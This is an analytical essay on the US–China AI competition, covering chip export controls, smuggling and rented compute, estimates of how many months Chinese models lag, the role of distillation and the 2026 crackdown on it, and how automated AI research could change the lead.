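China's own factories are therefore unlikely to end the American lead this decade, but China's access to American chips could change it much faster. 80,000 Hours reports that about two-thirds of China's AI compute will come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others, and rent the rest in foreign data centres.

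The US government restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and approved sales of the much stronger H200 in January 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so such a sale would add three million H100-equivalents to a Chinese stock of about two million at the end of 2025, shrinking the gap faster than Chinese factories could. No such sale has happened, because the Chinese government told its companies not to buy the chips, to protect its own chip industry.

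Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's researchers estimated it in two ways. First, they added up the missing chips reported in court cases and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered that total because some of the chips never reached China and raised it because investigators miss most smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each and got about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

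The range of estimates is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators find somewhere between 10% and 80% of it, with a central guess of 25% based partly on research on tax evasion. At the top of the range of smuggling estimates, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

A few large operations account for much of the known smuggling. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Such operations are vulnerable to enforcement. After Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of the trade may have moved to other routes, so smuggling probably fell by less.

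Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips without smuggling them by renting servers abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases full of hard drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the finished model. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway.

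### The November 2026 rule on renting

Until late 2026, American rules kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips but apparently not from renting them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because nothing physical was transferred. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reversed that advice on 19 November 2026. The bureau also maintains that a 2023 rule had already banned such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says this will surprise many companies in the business.

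Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. It exempts systems used only to recommend products or posts.

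The limit is low compared with frontier training. A developer could still rent enough chips in one place to train a good 2024 model, but not a leading 2026 one. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, so 750 similar chips could repeat it in about five months. The developer might also rent from several unconnected data centres, staying below the limit at each, and use them for separate experiments.

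The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that rented chips supply nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, the Hindustan Times reports. This roughly agrees with Epoch AI, which attributes a third of China's compute to smuggled chips but leaves rented chips out of the total. Including them would lower the smuggled share to about a quarter.

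A sudden loss of so much compute is close to a natural experiment on how much chips matter. Suppose China starts with a tenth of America's compute, counting the chips it rents, then loses all the rented chips and can't replace them. The gap grows from 10-fold to about 13-fold. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, the loss sets China back only about six weeks. Losing the smuggled chips as well would widen the gap to 18-fold and bring the total delay to about three months.

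The delay would be longer if most of China's growth had come from rental, because the calculation assumes the remaining compute keeps growing as fast as before. It would also be longer for laboratories that rent more than the average. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, has told analysts that Tencent will train its Hunyuan models more slowly and release updates late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that its shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years, and the company will train more of its Qwen models on chips it designs itself. Both companies are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are in a weaker position, because they make no profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money.

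These are early warnings from company executives, not measured effects. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chinese companies may also rent computing power elsewhere, such as in Japan or Kazakhstan, and Beijing could let in the many H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

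Even a clear slowdown in 2027 would be hard to attribute to the rule, because at about the same time American laboratories cracked down on distillation by Chinese companies and Nvidia introduced technology to track its chips' locations. Comparing laboratories that relied on rented chips with those that owned theirs would be more informative than looking at China as a whole, but it would be hard because Chinese companies publish little about their hardware.

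### Two ways to close a tenfold gap

Catching up depends more on the two sides' growth rates than on the size of the gap. If the leader has R times the follower's compute, and their stocks grow g-fold and f-fold a year, the ratio after t years is R × (g/f)^t. It reaches 1 after

T = ln(R) / ln(f/g)

If the leader expands 3.3-fold a year and the follower 4.3-fold, the follower needs ln(10)/ln(4.3/3.3) = 8.7 years to close a tenfold gap. If the leader slows to 1.5-fold a year while the follower grows 3.3-fold, closing the gap takes 2.9 years.

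| Starting gap | Leader 3.3-fold, follower 4.3-fold | Leader 1.5-fold, follower 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 6.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 10-fold | 8.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 16-fold | 10.5 years | 3.5 years |

Whether the gap is fivefold or sixteenfold is disputed, but it changes the answer by less than a factor of two, while a slowdown by the leader cuts the answer to a third.

The leader's rate in the first case is close to the recent pace. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's had been growing about fourfold a year. But neither side could keep this up for 8.7 years, because the leader's stock would have to grow more than 30,000-fold. Growth may already be slowing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

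The growth rate assumed for China is the less realistic one. To grow 4.3-fold in 2026, China's stock of two million H100-equivalents would need another 6.6 million. Huawei will make 880,000 that year, and all Chinese companies together perhaps 1.1 million. With domestic chips alone, China's stock would grow about 1.5-fold, and the gap would widen as long as the American stock grew faster than that.

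Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba has announced over $53 billion for three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. On average, each of the American companies would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. Kyle Chan told a committee of the House of Representatives that both export controls and a lack of capital hold Chinese laboratories back. Without export controls, Chinese companies would buy many more chips, but probably not as many as American companies.

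For the second case, American growth would have to slow sharply, and electricity is the most obvious reason it might. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than 50 times what Horinger uses now. China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, according to *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. Local opposition to data centres could slow American growth further. Fist, a researcher at the Institute for Progress, and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a political backlash could lead to broad bans on new data centres.

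But a power shortage would have to be severe to slow compute growth to 1.5-fold a year. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold, so each megawatt supported about a third more compute every year. At that rate, compute would still grow 1.5-fold a year if the power supply grew by only 12%. American companies could also build data centers abroad, as they already do.

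China would still need the chips. Growing 3.3-fold a year from two million H100-equivalents means adding about 50 million in the third year, several times Epoch AI's optimistic figure for Huawei's output in 2030. So before 2030, China could close the gap this quickly only by importing huge numbers of American chips. A power shortage in the United States might make such imports more likely, since Nvidia would have chips that its American customers couldn't power. A Chinese lead is easier to imagine after 2030. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a very serious chance of overtaking the United States by then, if it masters extreme ultraviolet lithography while the United States runs short of power.

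### Do export controls create their own competition?

Critics of the export controls argue that the controls will eventually destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* accepts that restrictions can work for a while, but says they encourage alternative suppliers, who tend to stay in business afterwards. A second CSIS paper, *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, grants that restrictions may buy time but favors having the United States invest in talent, education and research instead.

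Chinese chipmakers have gained market share at home. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors doubled in two years, reaching a fifth in 2025. The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But a domestic company's share also rises when foreign chips leave the market, even if it makes no more chips than before. The American lead depends more on how much compute China has than on who supplies it.

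Supporters of the controls, such as the Institute for Progress, reply that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet because controls on chipmaking equipment limit its production, and that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States sold. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. Memory supply limited Huawei's output, and Beijing turned away the H200 when Washington offered it. More American sales would therefore have added to China's compute without taking many orders that Huawei could have filled.

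Critics of export controls have a better case on software and on the longer term. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading laboratories kept finding its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei's software if a shortage of Nvidia chips forces them to use Huawei's. Selling Nvidia chips to China would weaken that pressure. But selling China chipmaking machines would remove the main limit on Huawei's output, so the argument for exporting chips doesn't extend to the machines.

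Companies on both sides have money at stake. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said that China was only nanoseconds behind and that selling it more Nvidia chips would keep its developers on American technology. Nvidia would earn revenue from those sales. Its immediate loss from the controls is probably small, because Amazon and other American customers want more chips than they can get. But Nvidia could lose the Chinese market for good.

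Anthropic favours tighter controls, most recently in a 2026 paper on scenarios for 2028. Tighter controls would weaken its Chinese competitors and leave more of a scarce supply of chips for American buyers. Anthropic is one of the largest of these buyers and spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Neither company's interest makes its argument wrong, but the estimates of Huawei's output are better evidence than either company's forecasts. These estimates suggest that the controls will probably preserve most of the lead in chips until about 2030 if Washington keeps and enforces them.

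## How much of the chip lead copying takes back

American developers have roughly ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, yet the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind the best American ones. This is partly because compute grows so fast that even a tenfold advantage is worth only a limited number of months. The rest must come from what Chinese developers invent or copy. If it is mostly copying, the United States could lengthen its lead by preventing the copying.

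### Turning scores into months

According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Each gap is the time between the first American model and the first Chinese model to reach a given score.

How far China appears to lag depends on which score is used for the comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and in Epoch AI's data no Chinese model beat that until April 2026, when Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. By that measure China was more than eight months behind, but the first American model to beat K2.6's score, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, came out only five months before K2.6. The scores are also imprecise. K2.6's margin of error runs from 148 to 159, a range that includes the scores of every OpenAI flagship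 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. American progress comes in bursts, so an 8-point gap can amount to four months or eight.

Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put Chinese models about four to seven months behind. The British government's AI Security Institute gave that range for the leading Chinese open-weight models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated 4.4 months from METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In December, 80,000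 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gave six and a half months.

All these figures are based on public release dates, so they probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The two-month figure is one writer's judgement, and the right correction changes with each release.

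### From sixteen times the compute to thirteen months

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation takes back about 6.5 of those months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which would cut the compute gap from sixteenfold to fourfold and halve the lead in months.

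The conversion formula gives almost the same result. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a sixteenfold lead amounts to ln(16)/ln(12) = 1.12 years, or 13.4 months. But the twelvefold rate is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, and estimates of how fast it improves differ widely.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Lead from 10 times the compute | Lead from 16 times the compute |
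|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | 14.5 months | 17.5 months |
| 3-fold | 11.1 months | 13.4 months |
| 10-fold | 7.5 months | 9.0 months |

If algorithmic progress is fast and the compute ratio is tenfold, the difference in compute alone predicts almost exactly the measured gap, leaving no reduction to attribute to distillation. If progress is slow and the ratio is sixteenfold, something must have shortened the gap by more than ten months.

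The ratio is also uncertain. ChinaTalk presents it as a comparison of laboratories and 80,000 Hours as a comparison of countries, and the two could differ. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from a fivefold national lead, which would be worth only 7.8 months. It also points out that both countries' chips are split among many companies and uses.

The formula also assumes that both sides have equally good methods, so 13 months is the lag for a developer that has a sixteenth of the leader's compute but gets every new method on the same day, not for a China that learns nothing from the United States. If the developer got new methods six months late, it would be about 16 months behind. Copying as a whole may therefore reduce China's lag by more than the 6.5 months that the institute attributes to distillation.

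Another calculation arrives at the measured gap without treating distillation separately. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an existing score falls. The rate is 16-fold a year with one way of averaging and 60-fold with another. If Chinese developers' compute also grows fourfold a year, they would make up a sixteenfold disadvantage in eight months at the first rate and six at the second. But these rates come from released models, some of which probably learned from other models' outputs, so the rates include any contribution from distillation but don't show its size.

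### What the R1 experiments can support

The institute based its estimate of the value of distillation partly on experiments that DeepSeek did with R1 in early 2025. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's outputs. The results below are for AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Model size is the number of parameters in use at once.

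| Model | Size | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated how much pretraining compute distillation had saved the student models. The savings were a factor of several on GPQA and a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Because these results differ so much, it is hard to say how much distillation helps a model overall.

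Evidence from broader sets of tests is also thin. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size using a sixth as much training text, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. They do only slightly worse on many tests, but much worse on some. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That is consistent with the institute's estimate of fourfold, but both estimates rely on the R1 experiments, so they are hardly independent.

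Conditions were also unusually good in those experiments. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, could see all of R1's reasoning, and was training students weaker than the teacher. A Chinese laboratory that distils an American model sees less of the reasoning and wants a model near the frontier. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 400*, describes research which found that as a teacher model improves, it becomes harder for its student to imitate, and the student eventually stops benefiting. So a follower that falls a long way behind may get less out of the best models.

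Some specialists think people overrate distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls it an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Epoch AI agrees that distillation can't replace reinforcement learning at scale. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, most distillation is fairly harmless work such as using a model to clean up existing data.

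### How much distillation there is

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. The three had exchanged about 16 million messages with Claude, roughly 13 million of them from MiniMax, which focused on programming. OpenAI and Google have published similar complaints, which Toner (2026) cited in Senate testimony. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of these, mostly about software engineering and long tasks.

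The number of messages doesn't show how much the companies learned from them, and the figures come from a competitor that wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. But there is independent evidence that distillation is common. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company and government documents, which found that the practice has spread from universities into ordinary industry. Most of that work seems intended to produce small, cheap models for particular jobs, which hardly affects the gap at the frontier.

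Distillation also saves the follower's chips, because the leader's data centres produce the answers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has learned something this way, others can distil it from that developer's model. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats an insider's unverified claim that Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) built recent models on DeepSeek's open releases. Compute still limits what a follower can do with the data. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that distilling at scale takes a lot of compute, so export controls restrict this kind of copying too.

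### Methods, purchases, people and theft

Developers can also copy a method without using the leader's model. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1.

Epoch AI points out that if most research compute goes into finding out what works, a competitor that already knows could in principle repeat the result at a fraction of the cost. But MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A follower also needs perhaps three months to train a new model once it understands the method, and the leader keeps advancing during that time.

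Waiting also makes training data cheaper. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical laboratories buys the newest reinforcement learning environments, while the other waits a few months, pays a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings on something else. Partly for this reason, ChinaTalk estimates that the total benefit to China from American progress is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

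When researchers change jobs, knowledge moves in both directions. Epoch AI says that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and better pay is probably one reason. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. These moves may therefore help the United States more than China, although 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's best graduates are staying in China.

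There is little public evidence on theft. A House committee report that ASIS International quotes mentions recent cases of trade-secret theft but is mostly about unauthorised access to American models. Stealing a finished model's weights (the numbers that training produces) would give a follower the whole model at once, and one theft could matter more than years of distillation. Neither the institute's estimate nor Epoch AI's measures this risk.

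Most of these channels work only while the leader is ahead. Training a model on another model's answers can't add knowledge that neither has, and a follower can buy last year's environments at a discount only if someone paid full price for them when they were new. Open publication and the movement of researchers could still help a country that had caught up, as could imported chips, which would work just as well if American developers stopped improving their models.

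### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 convinced many people that China had caught up, and Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, thezvi explains that part of the mistake was comparing the cost of V3's final training run with the whole budgets of American laboratories. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* notes that V3 was probably better than the original GPT-4 but came out 21 months later, when building such a model had become much easier.

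R1 is better evidence that a follower can keep up. It appeared a few months after o1 and took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1. A laboratory with far fewer chips had reproduced the most important new method of the period. But reinforcement learning still took little compute at the time. According to the Hindustan Times, American companies used about a twentieth of their compute for it and related techniques in early 2024 and now use more than half. A follower would therefore need far more chips to repeat R1's success.

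DeepSeek also didn't stay level with OpenAI. R1 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147 three months later. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, was still slightly below o3. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, it said it couldn't offer the Pro version to most customers because it lacked the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* also reports that American officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. Despite its efficient training, the company evidently still needed American hardware.

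ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes how Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-2026, alarmed Americans who had thought their country was pulling away. K3 was the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Such votes can hide large differences in ability. In one comparison, people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* puts K3 six to eight months behind the American frontier, a gap no smaller than the average since 2023.

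K3 is also expensive to run. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up Mozilla describes for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens, more than OpenAI and Anthropic charge for some versions of their flagships. K3 shows that a company with relatively little compute can still get near the frontier, at least in programming, but it doesn't show that this can be done cheaply.

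It is unclear whether K3 owes much to distillation. The director of the White House science office accused Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but offered no public proof. According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train a leading model. That is a good argument that Fable 5 didn't shape the whole model, but Moonshot could still have trained K3 on Fable 5's answers at a late stage, since distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models.

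### How far Chinese progress is homegrown

Even if distillation closes half of the expected gap, it doesn't account for half of China's progress. On the institute's figures, Chinese developers without distillation could still do what American developers did 13 months ago, using their own skill, published research, and chips that are partly American.

Chinese laboratories have plenty of skill. The Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, as measured by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in efficiency research, including DeepSeek's technique for shrinking the key-value cache.

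Better methods alone would explain the missing 6.5 months only if Chinese developers used compute about four times as efficiently as American ones. Mertens and colleagues found larger differences between individual companies, so this could be possible, but Epoch AI sees little reason to expect it across a whole country. A shortage of chips encourages laboratories to try risky ideas that a company with a huge training run at stake might avoid. But richer laboratories can pay for the best researchers, and OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models. American laboratories can also adopt whatever DeepSeek publishes.

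Chinese researchers' skill therefore probably explains the models' general quality better than it explains why they are closer to the frontier than we would expect from their developers' chips. The effects of skill and copying are hard to separate, because a laboratory needs good researchers to make use of copied answers.

In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff to stop distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leaders. Another report said the company wanted to avoid angering the White House. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. The company can tolerate this because it earns money elsewhere. His acknowledgement suggests that distillation helps even a rich company with many good researchers, though one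 founder's remark doesn't show how much.

### The crackdown of 2026

American laboratories began to share information about distillation in the spring of 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had set up for safety research, as a commentary from Fudan University points out. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic systems to detect suspicious customers. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation. The company says that early evidence shows a 90 to 99% fall in the data distillers collect, and that the measures might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers recovered hidden reasoning 54% of the time before the changes and less than 1% afterwards.

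A reduction of that size may still leave a follower with enough data. If 180 million messages fell by 90 to 99%, about 2 to 18 million would remain. The top of that range is slightly more than Anthropic reported for all three companies in February. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion, more than twice what it took to distil R1, while a 99% cut would leave only 1 billion. But the R1 students learned a narrow range of skills, and copying a frontier model's full range would take much more data.

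The measures protect some abilities better than others. Hiding the reasoning matters most in mathematics, where the answer may be a single number. In programming, customers have to receive the code, and followers can test whether it works and learn from it. ChinaTalk argues that programming is also where Chinese laboratories have copied most and come closest to the United States. Anthropic expects distillers to get around its defences, and access to Claude is resold on a large grey market. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies that distil covertly and on an industrial scale. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

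By November 2026 there were some signs of a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. At the start of September the best open model had been only about three points behind the leader.

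These numbers don't show that the crackdown worked. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index, and Anthropic had just released a much stronger model, which widens the gap on any index until the follower's next release. Chinese models released in November were probably also trained on data that their developers had collected before the new defences. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases, but the reported cause is a shortage of rented chips, which the November rule made worse. Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is about the usual gap.

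Anthropic, which would gain from both policies, argues that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a 12-month lead requires a twelvefold advantage in effective compute, which is plausible. A 24-month lead would require a 144-fold advantage, far more than any published estimate of the gap in compute.

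### If the leader slows down

Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise China will overtake them. The Hindustan Times reports a different view, which compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat. The skier can keep up and may sometimes move faster than the boat, but doesn't overtake it and slows down when the boat does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) conclude that policymakers should ask how large the gap would become if the United States slowed, which depends on how much of China's ability comes from American sources.

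In a simplified example, American developers stop improving their models today while Chinese developers continue at their normal pace. If the Chinese developers could build directly on everything they had copied, they would catch up in 6.5 months. At the other extreme, they would need 6.5 months to develop for themselves the methods and training tasks behind their present abilities, and another 6.5 to catch up. If the Americans slowed to half speed instead of stopping, catching up would take 13 months in the first case and 26 in the second. In this example, dependence on copying can delay a follower from catching up but not prevent it, and at most doubles the time needed.

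ChinaTalk examined two more realistic kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government restricts what laboratories can use, such as compute or AI systems that automate research. Losing half its compute once would set the leader back only 3.3 months (ln(2)/ln(12) = 0.28 years). ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions like this would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. But if a lasting cap stopped American compute from growing while efficiency still tripled each year, American developers would progress at 44% of their former speed and lose almost seven months of their lead every year to a rival that kept its pace.

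In the second scenario, laboratories keep developing at full speed but test new models for six months longer before releasing them. Chinese developers would then have only older models to distil. If distillation is worth about six months to them, they might fall behind by roughly the length of the delay, so the gap between released models would hardly change. The gap between the best models on each side, including unreleased ones, would stay the same or widen. The delay would not stop theft or gossip among researchers, so some of what the leader held back would still leak.

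Both scenarios assume that Chinese developers keep relying on American models. A successful crackdown on distillation would lengthen the American lead at first, but also make Chinese progress less dependent on what American laboratories release. Some Chinese executives think that copying keeps their companies in second place. If losing access forces more companies to develop models without copying, as ByteDance has chosen to do, the United States may later face rivals that are further behind but don't slow down when American laboratories do.

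## How automated AI research would change each kind of lead

A follower that stops copying has to find its own methods, and until recently finding them depended mostly on people. Laboratories competed for scarce researchers, and their chips limited how many ideas those researchers could test. Once a model can do research, a laboratory can add researchers by running more copies of the model. The number of copies it can run depends on its inference compute, so a lead in chips also becomes a lead in finding methods.

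Whitfill and Wu give an equation for the research labour a laboratory has once AI can fully replace a human researcher:

L = H + A × K / c

Suppose two laboratories each employ 1,000 human researchers. The leader has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers, and the follower has a tenth as many chips, so it can run 1,000. If human and AI researchers count equally, the leader has 5.5 times as much research labour. If algorithmic efficiency then doubles at both laboratories, each can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the ratio rises to 7. The more of the work AI does, the closer the ratio gets to ten, the ratio of their chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares such efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers.

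Current systems don't yet fit the equation. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. But laboratories have begun to buy research labour in this form. Willison (2026) discusses a chart, apparently of OpenAI's spending, in which the cost of AI use per researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Over 250 working days, that would be $150,000, about what DeepSeek pays a junior researcher.

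Automated research could also make an advantage in data depend more on chips. Human experts still build many of the tasks used in reinforcement learning, but Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design future ones. A laboratory with plenty of inference compute would then rely less on the vendors that now sell to both sides.

### How much research speed extra chips buy

Ten times the researchers don't make ten times the progress. Forethought's Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The reason Parrack gives is that research "parallelizes imperfectly". Economists usually express this as

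speed ratio = (compute ratio)^λ

where λ is 1 if parallel work causes no waste and lower if teams duplicate one another's efforts or wait for one another's results. Since 1.9 is about the square root of 3.5, Parrack's example implies a λ of about 0.5. With a λ of 0.3, the same chips would make research only 1.5 times as fast, and with 0.7, 2.4 times.

Nobody has measured λ for AI researchers. Thousands of copies of one model may all produce the same idea, which would lower λ, but they can also share results faster than people do. The AI Futures Project modelled a case in which AI makes the pool of research talent 1,000 times larger while chips stay fixed, and found that progress became only 25 times as fast. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.47, though for labour alone rather than all compute.

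Parrack uses the 1.9-fold figure to argue that the United States could run frontier research below its maximum speed for safety without falling behind. At equal capability, the American laboratory could match the speed of its Chinese counterpart with 29% of its own compute. If it used twice its counterpart's compute, it would still be 1.4 times as fast and could devote the remaining 43% of its own compute to safety and security. Parrack adds that going slower may sacrifice little, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

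Part of the argument doesn't depend on research speed. Parrack puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at 9 to 1. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much compute for running AI workers in the economy and the armed forces.

Pooling compute could weaken the first part of the argument. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute into one project while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. With a λ of 0.5, the American company would be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. The calculation also compares developers whose models are equally capable. If AI speeds up research enough, a developer that holds back may lose more than these figures suggest, because its rival may get the faster research first.

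### When the feedback sustains itself

An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, better methods affect later discoveries in two ways. They affect them directly, usually for the worse, because the easiest ideas are gone. They also make models more capable, and more capable models find methods faster. With A for algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ for the rate at which it improves, and C for capability, the total elasticity is

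E = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A)

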